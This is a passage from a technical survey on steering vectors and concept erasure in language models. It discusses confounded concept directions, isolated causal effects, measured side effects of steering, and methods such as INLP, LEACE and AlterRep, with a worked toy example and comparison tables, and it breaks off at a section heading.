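Changing a singular subject to plural, with everything else fixed, adds 2u to the state and raises y by 4. The researcher doesn't know u, so they use the difference of class means instead. D averages 0.6 among plural-subject sentences, so their average state is u + 0.6v. The average state for singular-subject sentences is −u − 0.6v. The difference is 2u + 1.2v, or (2.72, 0.96), and adding it raises y by 5.2. The extra 1.2 arises because the vector also raises D by 1.2, and each unit of D raises y by 1.

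A researcher who knows the value of D in each sentence can repair this vector by comparing the class means separately for each value. Among the 50 sentences with a plural nearby noun, the difference between the class means is exactly 2u, and the same holds among the other 50. Alternatively, a researcher who knows v and the average of D in each class can subtract 1.2v. *ConceptBasis* (2026) applies the same repair to images, where a direction for "airplane" also picks up the sky. It fits the directions for all labelled concepts in one joint regression, so each direction reflects what its own concept adds after accounting for the other labelled concepts, though unlabelled concepts can still confound it.

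Deleting a concept can distort the effect of another concept, even when the deleted direction is correct. Suppose a sentence has C = D = 1, so that h = (1.6, 0.8) and y = 3. Setting C to 0 and leaving D alone would give h = v and y = 1. Projecting out u instead gives h = (0, 0.8) and y = −0.2, because the projection removes everything that lies along u, including the 0.6 that was part of v. After the edit, y = −0.2D. The subject's number is gone, but the influence of the nearby noun has also shrunk to a fifth and changed sign.

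This error would be the same if C and D were independent, so labels for D would not fix it directly. The researcher needs to know the direction v, or at least its overlap with u and the value of D in this sentence. Given v, the researcher can choose r = (1, −0.75), which satisfies r·u = 1 and r·v = 0, so r·h gives the value of C regardless of D. Subtracting (r·h)u from the state h then gives (0.6, 0.8) and y = 1, the correct value.

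Making steering vectors perpendicular to one another, which many researchers do to prevent interference, makes things worse in the example. The part of u perpendicular to v is u − 0.6v, so adding it raises C by 1 but lowers D by 0.6, and y rises by 1.4 instead of 2. Making the vectors perpendicular would help if the true u and v were perpendicular and the researcher's estimate of u had mistakenly included some of v.

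The published results are mixed, as one would expect if both situations occur. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) made the directions for "beard" and "necktie", which go together in photographs of men, closer to perpendicular, and editing one then had less effect on the other. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found cosines of 0.68 between the directions for extraversion and openness and −0.55 between those for agreeableness and neuroticism (0 would mean perpendicular). Forcing all the directions to be perpendicular substantially weakened the steering. The paper attributes this to the removal of shared components, which takes the vectors away from the model's natural activations. Another possible reason, suggested by the arithmetic above, is that a "cleaned" vector can push the other trait the opposite way.

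So far the correlation between C and D has been an accident of the dataset. Now let D stand for whether the model expects the pronoun "they", and suppose that an earlier layer works this out partly from the subject. Making the subject plural in the text then raises D by 1.2 on average. The same 100 hidden states and the same class means fit this story equally well, but the right answers differ:

| | D merely accompanies C | D is a consequence of C |
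|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the difference of class means | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Total effect of C | 4 | 5.2 |
| Isolated effect of C | 4 | 4 |

We can tell which column applies by changing "boy" to "boys" in the text, because this changes the expected pronoun but leaves "keys" plural. We can't tell from the hidden states alone.

### Isolated effects and omitted variables

Researchers who study how texts affect readers have worked out the formal side of this. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text X into a focal part a(X), the attribute of interest, and a non-focal part aᶜ(X), which is everything else. In a collection of film scripts, for instance, the focal attribute might be humour. Humorous scripts also tend to be more optimistic. What Lin and colleagues call the natural effect of humour includes the effect of that extra optimism.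 The isolated effect compares humorous and humourless texts whose non-focal parts follow the same distribution, P*:

isolated effect = average over aᶜ drawn from P* of [Y(a = 1, aᶜ) − Y(a = 0, aᶜ)]

In the toy example, the natural effect is 5.2 and the isolated effect is 4. The choice of P* doesn't change the isolated effect there, because C adds the same amount to y whatever D is. If C and D interacted, the choice would matter, and a single figure for "the effect of number" would be incomplete without P*. For example, with y = 2C + D + 0.5CD, changing the subject from singular to plural raises y by 5 when the nearby noun is plural and by 3 when it is singular. The isolated effect is then 4 if P* is the mix of nearby nouns in all 100 sentences, but 4.6 if P* is the mix found with plural subjects.

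To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, Lin and colleagues give more weight to rare combinations. A text's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its focal value given its non-focal part. In the toy data, a plural subject has probability 0.8 next to a plural noun and 0.2 next to a singular one, so the 40 common sentences in each row get a weight of 1.25 and the 10 rare ones a weight of 5. The weighted averages of y are 2 and −2, which gives the correct difference of 4. Lin and colleagues combine these weights with a model that predicts the outcome, so the estimate is right as long as either the weights or the predictions are right.

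Nobody can measure the entire non-focal part of a text, so any practical estimate leaves something out. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Lin and colleagues bound it by

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ², called fidelity, is the mean squared error in predicting the outcome from the focal attribute and the available description of the rest. ν², called overlap, is the mean squared weight. Smaller values are better for both. The analyst must assume values for C_Y and C_D, which express how much the missing variables would add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights, respectively.

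Suppose we ignore D in the toy example. Predicting y from C alone leaves σ² = 0.64, and every weight is 2, so ν² = 4. D would explain all of the remaining variation in y, so C_Y = 1. Including D would raise the mean squared weight from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56.25 per cent. If we take that proportion as C_D², then C_D = 0.75. The bound is 0.8 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 1.2, which in this example equals the error from ignoring D.

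Researchers don't know C_Y and C_D in real studies, so Lin and colleagues divide the estimated effect by σν to get a "robustness value". In the example, this is 5.2 / 1.6 = 3.25. The product of C_Y and C_D would have to reach 3.25 to put the sign of the effect in doubt, and it is 0.75. So the conclusion that plural subjects favour "open" is safe, although the estimated effect is 30 per cent too large.

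### Why controlling for more can make things worse

A richer description of the text, such as a language model's embedding (a vector summarising the whole passage), improves fidelity but tends to ruin overlap, as near-complete descriptions of a text generally do. If the description predicts the subject's number with 80 per cent accuracy, as D does in the toy data, ν² is 6.25. At 99 per cent accuracy, ν² is about 101, and a handful of unusual sentences dominates the estimate.

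*The Confounder Trap* turns this into a theorem. Let R be the error rate of the best possible classifier that guesses the treatment from the description. Then the share of documents whose probability of treatment lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. Even the best guess is wrong at least a fraction α of the time in that range, so a larger share would push the total error above R. If a classifier can identify the treatment with 1 per cent error, at most a tenth of the documents have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the rest have very few comparable documents in the other treatment group.

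A good description should therefore predict the treatment exactly as well as the confounders do, which in the toy data means an error of 20 per cent. A higher error suggests that the description leaves out some confounding, and a lower error suggests that it also encodes the treatment itself.

Two 2026 papers propose different solutions. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* removes everything related to the target concept from each steered text's embedding, then controls for what remains. In semi-synthetic simulations, this gave consistently better estimates than controlling for the full embedding. *The Confounder Trap* argues against erasing all information about the treatment, because a confounder by definition predicts the treatment and will be erased along with it. It instead proposes hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. With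 "loved" and "hated" hidden, the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" differ only in what they are about.

The toy example supports the objection, at least for a simple linear version of erasure. Removing from D everything that C predicts leaves D − 0.6C, and y = 2.6C + (D − 0.6C). A regression that controls for this remainder gives C a coefficient of 2.6, and so an effect of 5.2, the same as with no control. The simulations show that removal can still help in other settings. It is safe when the removed information only reflects the treatment, but harmful when some of it is a confounder.

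### What carries over to hidden states

All three papers study the effects of texts on outcomes such as readers' reactions, not the effects of edits inside a network. Some of their difficulties don't arise for such edits. We can run the model on both the original state and the edited one, so comparing them requires neither weighting nor overlap.

The overlap problem also arises when researchers look for the direction to edit. If the two nouns always agree in number, the difference of class means is 2u + 2v, and no regression can separate the two parts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar real case involving warmth and sycophancy. The researchers had designed each training example to show only one of the traits, but some showed both, and hardly any states were warm without being sycophantic. Making the two vectors perpendicular gave a clearer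 picture but could not supply the missing examples.

Masking is harder to transfer to hidden states. An analyst can hide the word "loved" in a document and keep "book", but in a hidden state the same entries carry both concepts. An analyst can instead mask a word in the input, such as "boys", but the model then processes a different sentence.

The distinction between natural and isolated effects still applies here, as does the need to specify what stays fixed. A steering vector computed from class means estimates something like a natural effect, in which the target concept changes along with the concepts that usually accompany it. That is the wrong quantity for a claim that the model uses politeness rather than, say, formality.

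### Concepts that can vary freely

An intervention can isolate one concept's effect from another's only if the first concept can change while the second stays fixed. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, since English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. Changing a word from English to French and changing it from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

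They then ask what a vector must be like to change one separable concept without changing the other. They write λ for the context's final vector and γ(y) for the vector of a possible next word y:

P(y | context) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y))

Each concept W therefore has two directions. One, λ_W, lives among the context vectors, and adding it to λ changes the concept. The other, γ_W, lives among the word vectors and points the way from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and so on. It determines how the output responds. For a separable concept Z, the log odds between two words that differ only in Z are proportional to λ·γ_Z. Adding c·λ_W to the context changes this by an amount proportional to c(λ_W·γ_Z), so the edit leaves Z alone exactly when

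λ_W·γ_Z = 0

In the toy example, u and v are the directions for adding C and D. The vector r = (1, −0.75) reads C, and the reader for D is (0, 1.25). The overlap of u with v is 0.6, yet adding u doesn't change D, because u is perpendicular to D's reader. Researchers who check that two steering vectors are perpendicular to each other are not testing whether each is perpendicular to the other concept's reader.

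Park and colleagues also explain why ordinary angles may mean little here. One can stretch or skew the space of word vectors and make a compensating change to the context vectors, and every probability stays the same. The angles between concept directions do not. Training, which depends only on the probabilities, gives no reason for separable concepts to be at right angles. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and estimate it as

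⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The estimate rests on an assumption about words drawn evenly from the vocabulary: knowing that such a word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Ordinary text might well violate this, for instance if French texts were more often about men, and a probe trained on such text would absorb the correlation. Even with the assumption, the formula is one choice from a family of inner products that would do equally well.

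In LLaMA-2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts tested had a roughly consistent direction under this measure, and the directions for most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. Adding the male-to-female direction in contexts such as "Long live the" raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the same measure to 28 pairs of languages in three newer models. Most directions for pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues warn that this alone proves little, since directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular anyway. The exceptions are more informative because they reflected similarities between the languages. Steering along the language directions shifted the odds of individual words but gave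 only limited control over the text the models wrote.

This theory covers only the last step of the computation, where a single multiplication leads to the output. At intermediate layers, many later components use the state, each in its own way and often nonlinearly, and Park and colleagues leave that case to future work. The definition also applies only to concepts that the next word expresses. The verb's number and tense qualify ("is", "are", "was", "were"), but the grammatical number of "keys" does not, because no form of the verb reveals it. The theory therefore does not cover the main non-target concept in the grammar example.

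### More features than dimensions

Concept directions may also overlap because a network represents many more features than its hidden state has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so an edit to one feature will slightly change others.

*Superposition Without Interference?* works out how much this matters in a simple model. The state is a sum of features, each stored along its own unit vector fⱼ, and later layers read each feature along the same vector. Increasing feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature k by δ(fₖ·fⱼ). The researchers compare the output after this edit with the output after an ideal edit that changes only feature j. They bound the squared gap between the two outputs, averaged over features, by a sum of two terms. The first comes from interference among the features already active and is present even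 without an edit. The second grows with δ² and with the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the other features.

Isolated edits are thus possible in this model when that sum is small and few features are active at once. Having every pair of features nearly perpendicular may not be enough. The Welch bound, a general result the paper cites, implies that with d directions in m dimensions, an average feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least d/m − 1. The experiments used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries, so the minimum is about 27. Typical overlaps as small as 0.02 could produce that total. At this scale the guarantee may be too loose to be useful, and the case for isolated edits rests on the experiments.

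The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it. This did not reduce accuracy on school mathematics problems. They then swapped out features representing first names and examined 3,960 worked problems. In one, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" produced a solution about Aquaman that still gave the correct answer, 624 pages. Stronger penalties made such swaps cleaner, which is good evidence that less overlap permits more isolated edits, but only in a model altered for the purpose. Features overlapped most without the penalty, so edits to an unaltered model can't be expected to be as isolated.

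### Measured side effects of steering

Several groups have now measured what else changes when they steer a model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* offers a compact test on Llama 3.1 8B. An edit might change the model's answer to "Paris is part of" from France to Germany, by subtracting one concept vector and adding another. The researchers apply the same edit to a word from a third category, one that belongs to neither France nor Germany and that the model had placed correctly. The side effect is the share of these words that the model now gets wrong. They compared three sources of concept vectors:

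| Source of the vectors | Edits that worked | Side effect | Side effect ÷ edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps fitted to the model's own computation | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Average state of the category's members | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The fitted maps clearly beat the classifier, with many more successes for almost the same damage. Simple averages do the least damage but also have the fewest successes, and their damage relative to successes is no lower than that of the maps. Selectivity scores therefore mean little without a measure of how well the edit worked.

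Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. In three models they steered with every vector that reliably changed its own behaviour, about 50 per model, and had another language model score the answers on all 67. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007, so disturbing a model at random doesn't account for these changes.

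The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. None of the similarity measures that Ong and colleagues tried explained more than 23 per cent of the variation. A vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction could still change refusals.

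Lopsided effects are to be expected given the distinction between adding and reading, because the effect of steering A on B depends on A's steering vector and B's reader, while the effect of steering B on A depends on B's steering vector and A's reader. Ong and colleagues based their forecasts on this idea. They estimated from ordinary text how a change at the steered layer affects a later one, and multiplied the result by a probe for the other behaviour. Among the tenth of effects they forecast to be largest, they predicted the correct sign in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Their forecasts of size were less useful than knowing which behaviours tend to be sensitive.

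Stronger steering generally causes more side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. As they increased the strength, the expression of the target concept and the combined side effects usually rose together. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more combined side effects. The side effects can also depend on the language of the prompt. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, difference-of-means steering in the smaller model expressed the concept about as well as with English prompts, but the loss in relevance to the user's request more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale.

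*SteeringSafety* (2025) tracks how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others, across nine areas that include refusal, hallucination and bias. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures the expected shift of the hidden state towards non-target directions. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, larger shifts went with lower accuracy across six benchmarks (correlation stronger than −0.9).

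These measurements show that steering a behaviour with today's vectors rarely changes that behaviour alone, but they give less evidence about why. In the experiments of Yang, Jiang and colleagues, weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and steering the opposite way removed or reversed the gain, which suggests a specific link between concepts rather than general damage. Such a link could come from confounded training examples or overlapping directions, or the target behaviour could itself entail the other change. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in their table of effects. A model that becomes more concise will almost unavoidably explain less, so the lost explanation is a consequence of concision and not a separate off-target effect of the vector.

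One way to separate these possibilities would be to produce the same behaviour with another method, such as a prompt asking for short answers, and adjust the two so that the answers are equally concise. Side effects that appear only with the vector would then be the most likely to come from the edit. Those that appear with both could be consequences of concision, although a prompt can also introduce unwanted associations.

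## Does erasing a concept from the hidden state isolate its effect?

Researchers can delete a concept from the hidden state, rather than push it one way or the other, and check whether the model still does its task. If BERT relies on the subject's grammatical number to choose between "opens" and "open", deleting that information should make it choose the wrong form more often. If its accuracy doesn't drop, it was not relying on what the researchers deleted.

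If a model chooses worse after a concept is deleted from its hidden state, that is evidence that it used the concept, but only if the deletion removed nothing else. If its choice does not change, that is evidence that it did not use the concept, but only if the deletion removed the concept completely.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which became the standard removal method. It works as follows:

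1. Label a set of hidden states with the concept's value and train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. Project every state onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that make no difference to its output. For a concept with two values, this removes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states. It usually still beats chance, because several directions can each partly predict the concept.
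4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. The product of all the projections is the edit.

In the two-noun example from the previous section, erasing the subject's number also erases the nearby noun's. The state was h = C·u + D·v and the output y = 2C + D, where C is the subject's number, D is the nearby noun's number, and the two had a correlation of 0.6. If the classifier picks the direction that separates singular from plural subjects by the widest gap, that direction is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting it out leaves (D + 0.6C)·v, so v now carries the subject's number as well as the nearby noun's. A second classifier can predict C from this remainder with 80 per cent accuracy, so INLP removes v too, leaving nothing. The output is then 0 for every sentence, and a researcher would attribute all the damage to losing the subject's number, although some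 of it came from losing the nearby noun's. Real hidden states have hundreds of spare directions, so the damage is less complete, but some of it can still come from losing information other than the target concept.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test what information a model uses. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

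Any large edit might harm BERT's predictions, so the experiment includes two controls. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If that does as much harm as removing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The other gives the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the output stage. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the damage.

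In the version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy without any edit was about 94 per cent:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
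| Named entity type | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties at this point but not the phrase boundaries, although a probe could decode the boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much harm removing the property did, though six properties are too few to establish much.

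Some details suggest that part of speech does matter. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at filling in masked words from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners, but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. BERT also began to predict "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a", which are errors that a loss of grammatical category would produce.

The result for grammatical role is much weaker. INLP had removed nearly all the information in BERT's 768-entry states, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74 per cent, so other information had been lost too. Even a full recovery would not prove that the edit was selective because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledged, a model that has the correct labels may be able to compensate for losing unrelated properties.

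### Removing less

Later methods tried to block linear classifiers with fewer changes. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) fixed the number of directions in advance and cast the search as a game, in a method known as RLACE. One player chooses a projection P to hide the concept, and the other chooses a linear classifier θ to recover it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

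min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

where xₙ is a state, yₙ its label and ℓ the classifier's loss. INLP removes whatever direction the current classifier happens to use, whereas RLACE looks for the projection that leaves the best possible classifier worst off. Removing a single direction was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers.

Mean projection removes the direction between class averages without using a classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less.

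*LEACE* (2023) explained why averages are enough. A linear classifier's average output on a class depends only on the average state of that class, and under the usual convex losses the spread around that average can never improve the expected loss. If all classes have the same average state, then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the state. The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what a method has to produce. Among all the linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that do this, LEACE makes the smallest change in mean squared distance:

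r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average state and W rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction.

The two-noun example shows how much this helps:

| Edit | State afterwards | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: set C to 0, leave D alone | D·v | D |
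| INLP, one round | (D + 0.6C)·v | D + 0.6C |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE, fitted to the correlated sentences | (D − 0.6C)·v | D − 0.6C |
| LEACE, fitted to sentences where C and D vary independently | D·v | D |

LEACE estimates the effect exactly with independent nouns, even though u and v overlap. The previous section showed that an ordinary projection along u fails in that case. With correlated nouns, LEACE also deletes the part of D that C predicts, so the estimate is again 30 per cent too large.

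*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with the newer methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removal and, in brackets, the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.1 per cent.

| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
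|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repetition, INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties, including fine part of speech, which had passed easily in 2020. INLP's results vary from run to run, and the repetition needed more projections. The other methods passed every time, but the effects they found were far smaller. Removing grammatical role lowered BERT's accuracy by about 87 percentage points in the original study and by only about 7 with LEACE. Most of the original drop therefore came from other damage INLP did to the representation. The control is also easier to pass with the newer methods, because LEACE removes 41 directions for grammatical role, and removing 41 random directions out of 768 hardly affects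 BERT. Removing almost any useful information would pass that test, whether or not it concerned grammatical role.

INLP remains in use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative.

### Can the concept survive removal?

LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers only, and the rest of a network is not linear. In the two-noun example, LEACE fitted to correlated sentences leaves a single number, D − 0.6C, which takes four values:

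| | Nearby noun plural | Nearby noun singular |
|---|---|---|
| Subject plural | 0.4 (40 sentences) | −1.6 (10 sentences) |
| Subject singular | 1.6 (10 sentences) | −0.4 (40 sentences) |

The averages for plural and singular subjects are both 0, as the theorem requires. But all four values differ, so a nonlinear function can recover whether the subject is singular or plural in every sentence. The sign of the value alone gives the right answer in 80 of the 100 sentences. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits a classifier's expected loss, not the accuracy of a simple threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that rankings can remain informative after the class averages become equal.

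The same paper contrasts this guarantee, which applies to the whole dataset, with a stricter one that applies within each class of the task. The difference matters here too, because a linear classifier can perfectly separate singular from plural subjects among sentences with a plural nearby noun. In those sentences, the value left after erasure is 0.4 for every plural subject and 1.6 for every singular one. If an attention head fetched the nearby noun's number from the word "keys", the network would have enough information to work out the subject's number despite the erasure.

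*LEACE* addresses the problem of later layers with "concept scrubbing", which applies the edit at every layer in turn. The paper also argues that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, since networks seem to store features in linear subspaces. This argument assumes that the concept is stored linearly, which the guarantee does not support.

Elazar and colleagues had already found that a concept erased from one layer can be detectable again in later ones. With the input words unmasked, they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later layers. Those probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. Some of the information may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have reconstructed it from what was left. Elazar and colleagues suggested that removing phrase boundaries may have done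 no harm because BERT processes them in an earlier layer than the one they edited.

### Can removal delete the wrong concept?

In the two-noun example, INLP does harm because the two directions overlap. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that INLP can do similar harm even when the concepts occupy separate entries in the state.

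A trained probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own entries are enough to predict the concept perfectly. The usual training methods favour the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps to separate those nearest examples, giving it some weight tilts the boundary towards it and widens the margin.

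INLP then removes the state's component along this tilted direction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using their gender. The projection meant to remove gender mixes the two features and can reverse the profession feature for some people, so the classifier's output now depends on gender. Further rounds can't undo the mixing, and enough of them may destroy all the information in the state.

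The proof assumes a fixed, perfectly disentangled state, but experiments on three text tasks and one synthetic task supported its conclusion. The more closely the concept was correlated with the main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. When a classifier did not use the concept, removal either lowered its accuracy or made it start using the concept. Under amnesic probing, that lower accuracy would be taken as evidence that the classifier had used the concept before removal.

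A random-direction control doesn't protect against this error, since removing a feature that is useful for the task will affect the output more than removing a random direction. LEACE avoids the tilted boundary because it trains no probe, but it removes everything linearly correlated with the label, whatever the source of the correlation. Better data would help more than a better projection, as the last row of the comparison of edits suggests.

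### Building the controls in

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) tried to account for correlated concepts during removal. The researchers choose a treated concept, which the model should forget, and a control concept, which it should keep. They then train BERT further on two tasks at once. An adversarial task penalises hidden states from which a classifier can predict the treated concept, and an ordinary task rewards states that still predict the control concept. The researchers estimate the treated concept's effect as the difference between a classifier's outputs on the old and new states.

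They also built datasets with true counterfactuals, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of the person described. Running a classifier on both sentences in a pair shows how changing the text affects its output, and the estimate can be checked against that effect. Few removal studies have data that allow this check.

With this method, the researcher has to know which concepts to protect, and the further training changes the model. Elazar and colleagues wanted to study BERT as it was, so they rejected adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues also found that adversarial training often left about as much of the concept in the state as ordinary training did.

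*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Svete and colleagues, 2023) defines a good concept subspace for a fixed model. The part of the hidden state inside the subspace should contain all the information about the concept and nothing else about the next word, while the part outside should contain everything except the concept. Because the two parts can be correlated, the researchers evaluate the subspace as if they varied independently, pairing the inside part of one state with the outside part of another. By this standard, linear erasure removed most of the information about a verb's number.

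A researcher can also use their criteria to detect that no suitable subspace exists before interpreting any change in the output. None exists in the two-noun example, because a perpendicular split can keep the subject's number out of one part or the nearby noun's number out of the other, but not both.

### Scoring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of an edit directly, whatever method produced it. Their study first appeared in 2024, and the version published in December 2025 covers BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models.

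Canby and colleagues fit the edits on one set of sentences and use a separate set to train two validation probes, one for the subject's number and one for the nearby noun's. The two numbers are correlated in natural text. Among the test sentences that have a nearby noun, that noun is plural after roughly 14 per cent of singular subjects and 29 per cent of plural ones. To keep each probe from using one noun as a clue to the other, the researchers select training sentences in which the two numbers are nearly independent. They train the probes only on unedited states.

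The scores compare probabilities by total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Let p be the subject probe's distribution after the edit and p* the distribution a perfect edit would give. For an edit that sets the subject to plural, p* puts all the probability on plural. For removal, p* is 50–50. Let q and q′ be the nearby-noun probe's distributions before and after the edit. Then

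completeness C = 1 − TV(p, p*)

selectivity S = 1 − TV(q′, q) / m

reliability R = 2CS / (C + S)

where m is the largest distance any edit could produce from q. For removal, the distance in the completeness score is likewise rescaled, so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so an edit that does badly on either gets a low mark.

Suppose that after an edit to "the boy with the keys", the subject probe assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a plural subject, but the other probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Completeness is then 0.8, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78, and reliability is 0.79.

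Canby and colleagues compared two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, with four methods that set the concept to its opposite value. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but pushes the state across their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The other three come from research on fooling classifiers. FGSM moves each entry of the state up or down by the same small amount, whichever makes a nonlinear probe's current answer less likely. PGD does this in many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several such attacks. The table gives the last-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting.

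| Method | BERT: completeness | BERT: selectivity | BERT: reliability | GPT-2: reliability | Pythia-160M: reliability | Pythia-1.4B: reliability | Pythia-6.9B: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
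| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

All the methods showed a trade-off. Stronger settings changed the subject's number more fully but disturbed the nearby noun's number more.

In BERT, removal was far less reliable than AlterRep. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned, on average, a probability of about 83 per cent to one of the two values. But INLP beat AlterRep in all three Pythia models, by a wide margin in the two larger ones. The best method for setting the opposite value still beat removal in every model.

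The three nonlinear methods were more reliable than the linear ones in every layer of every model, except the last three layers of BERT, where AlterRep did best. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods did much better in the first and last layers than in the middle layers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may encode number nonlinearly, but they note that not all their results fit this explanation. The methods ranked in much the same order when linear validation probes replaced the nonlinear ones.

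More complete edits also had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT originally chose the right form in 98.6 per cent of sentences. Edits that set the opposite value could reduce this almost to zero, while removal had less effect. Some of that gap is expected, because setting the wrong grammatical number should make BERT choose the wrong verb, whereas perfect removal should only make it guess.

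### What the scores can miss

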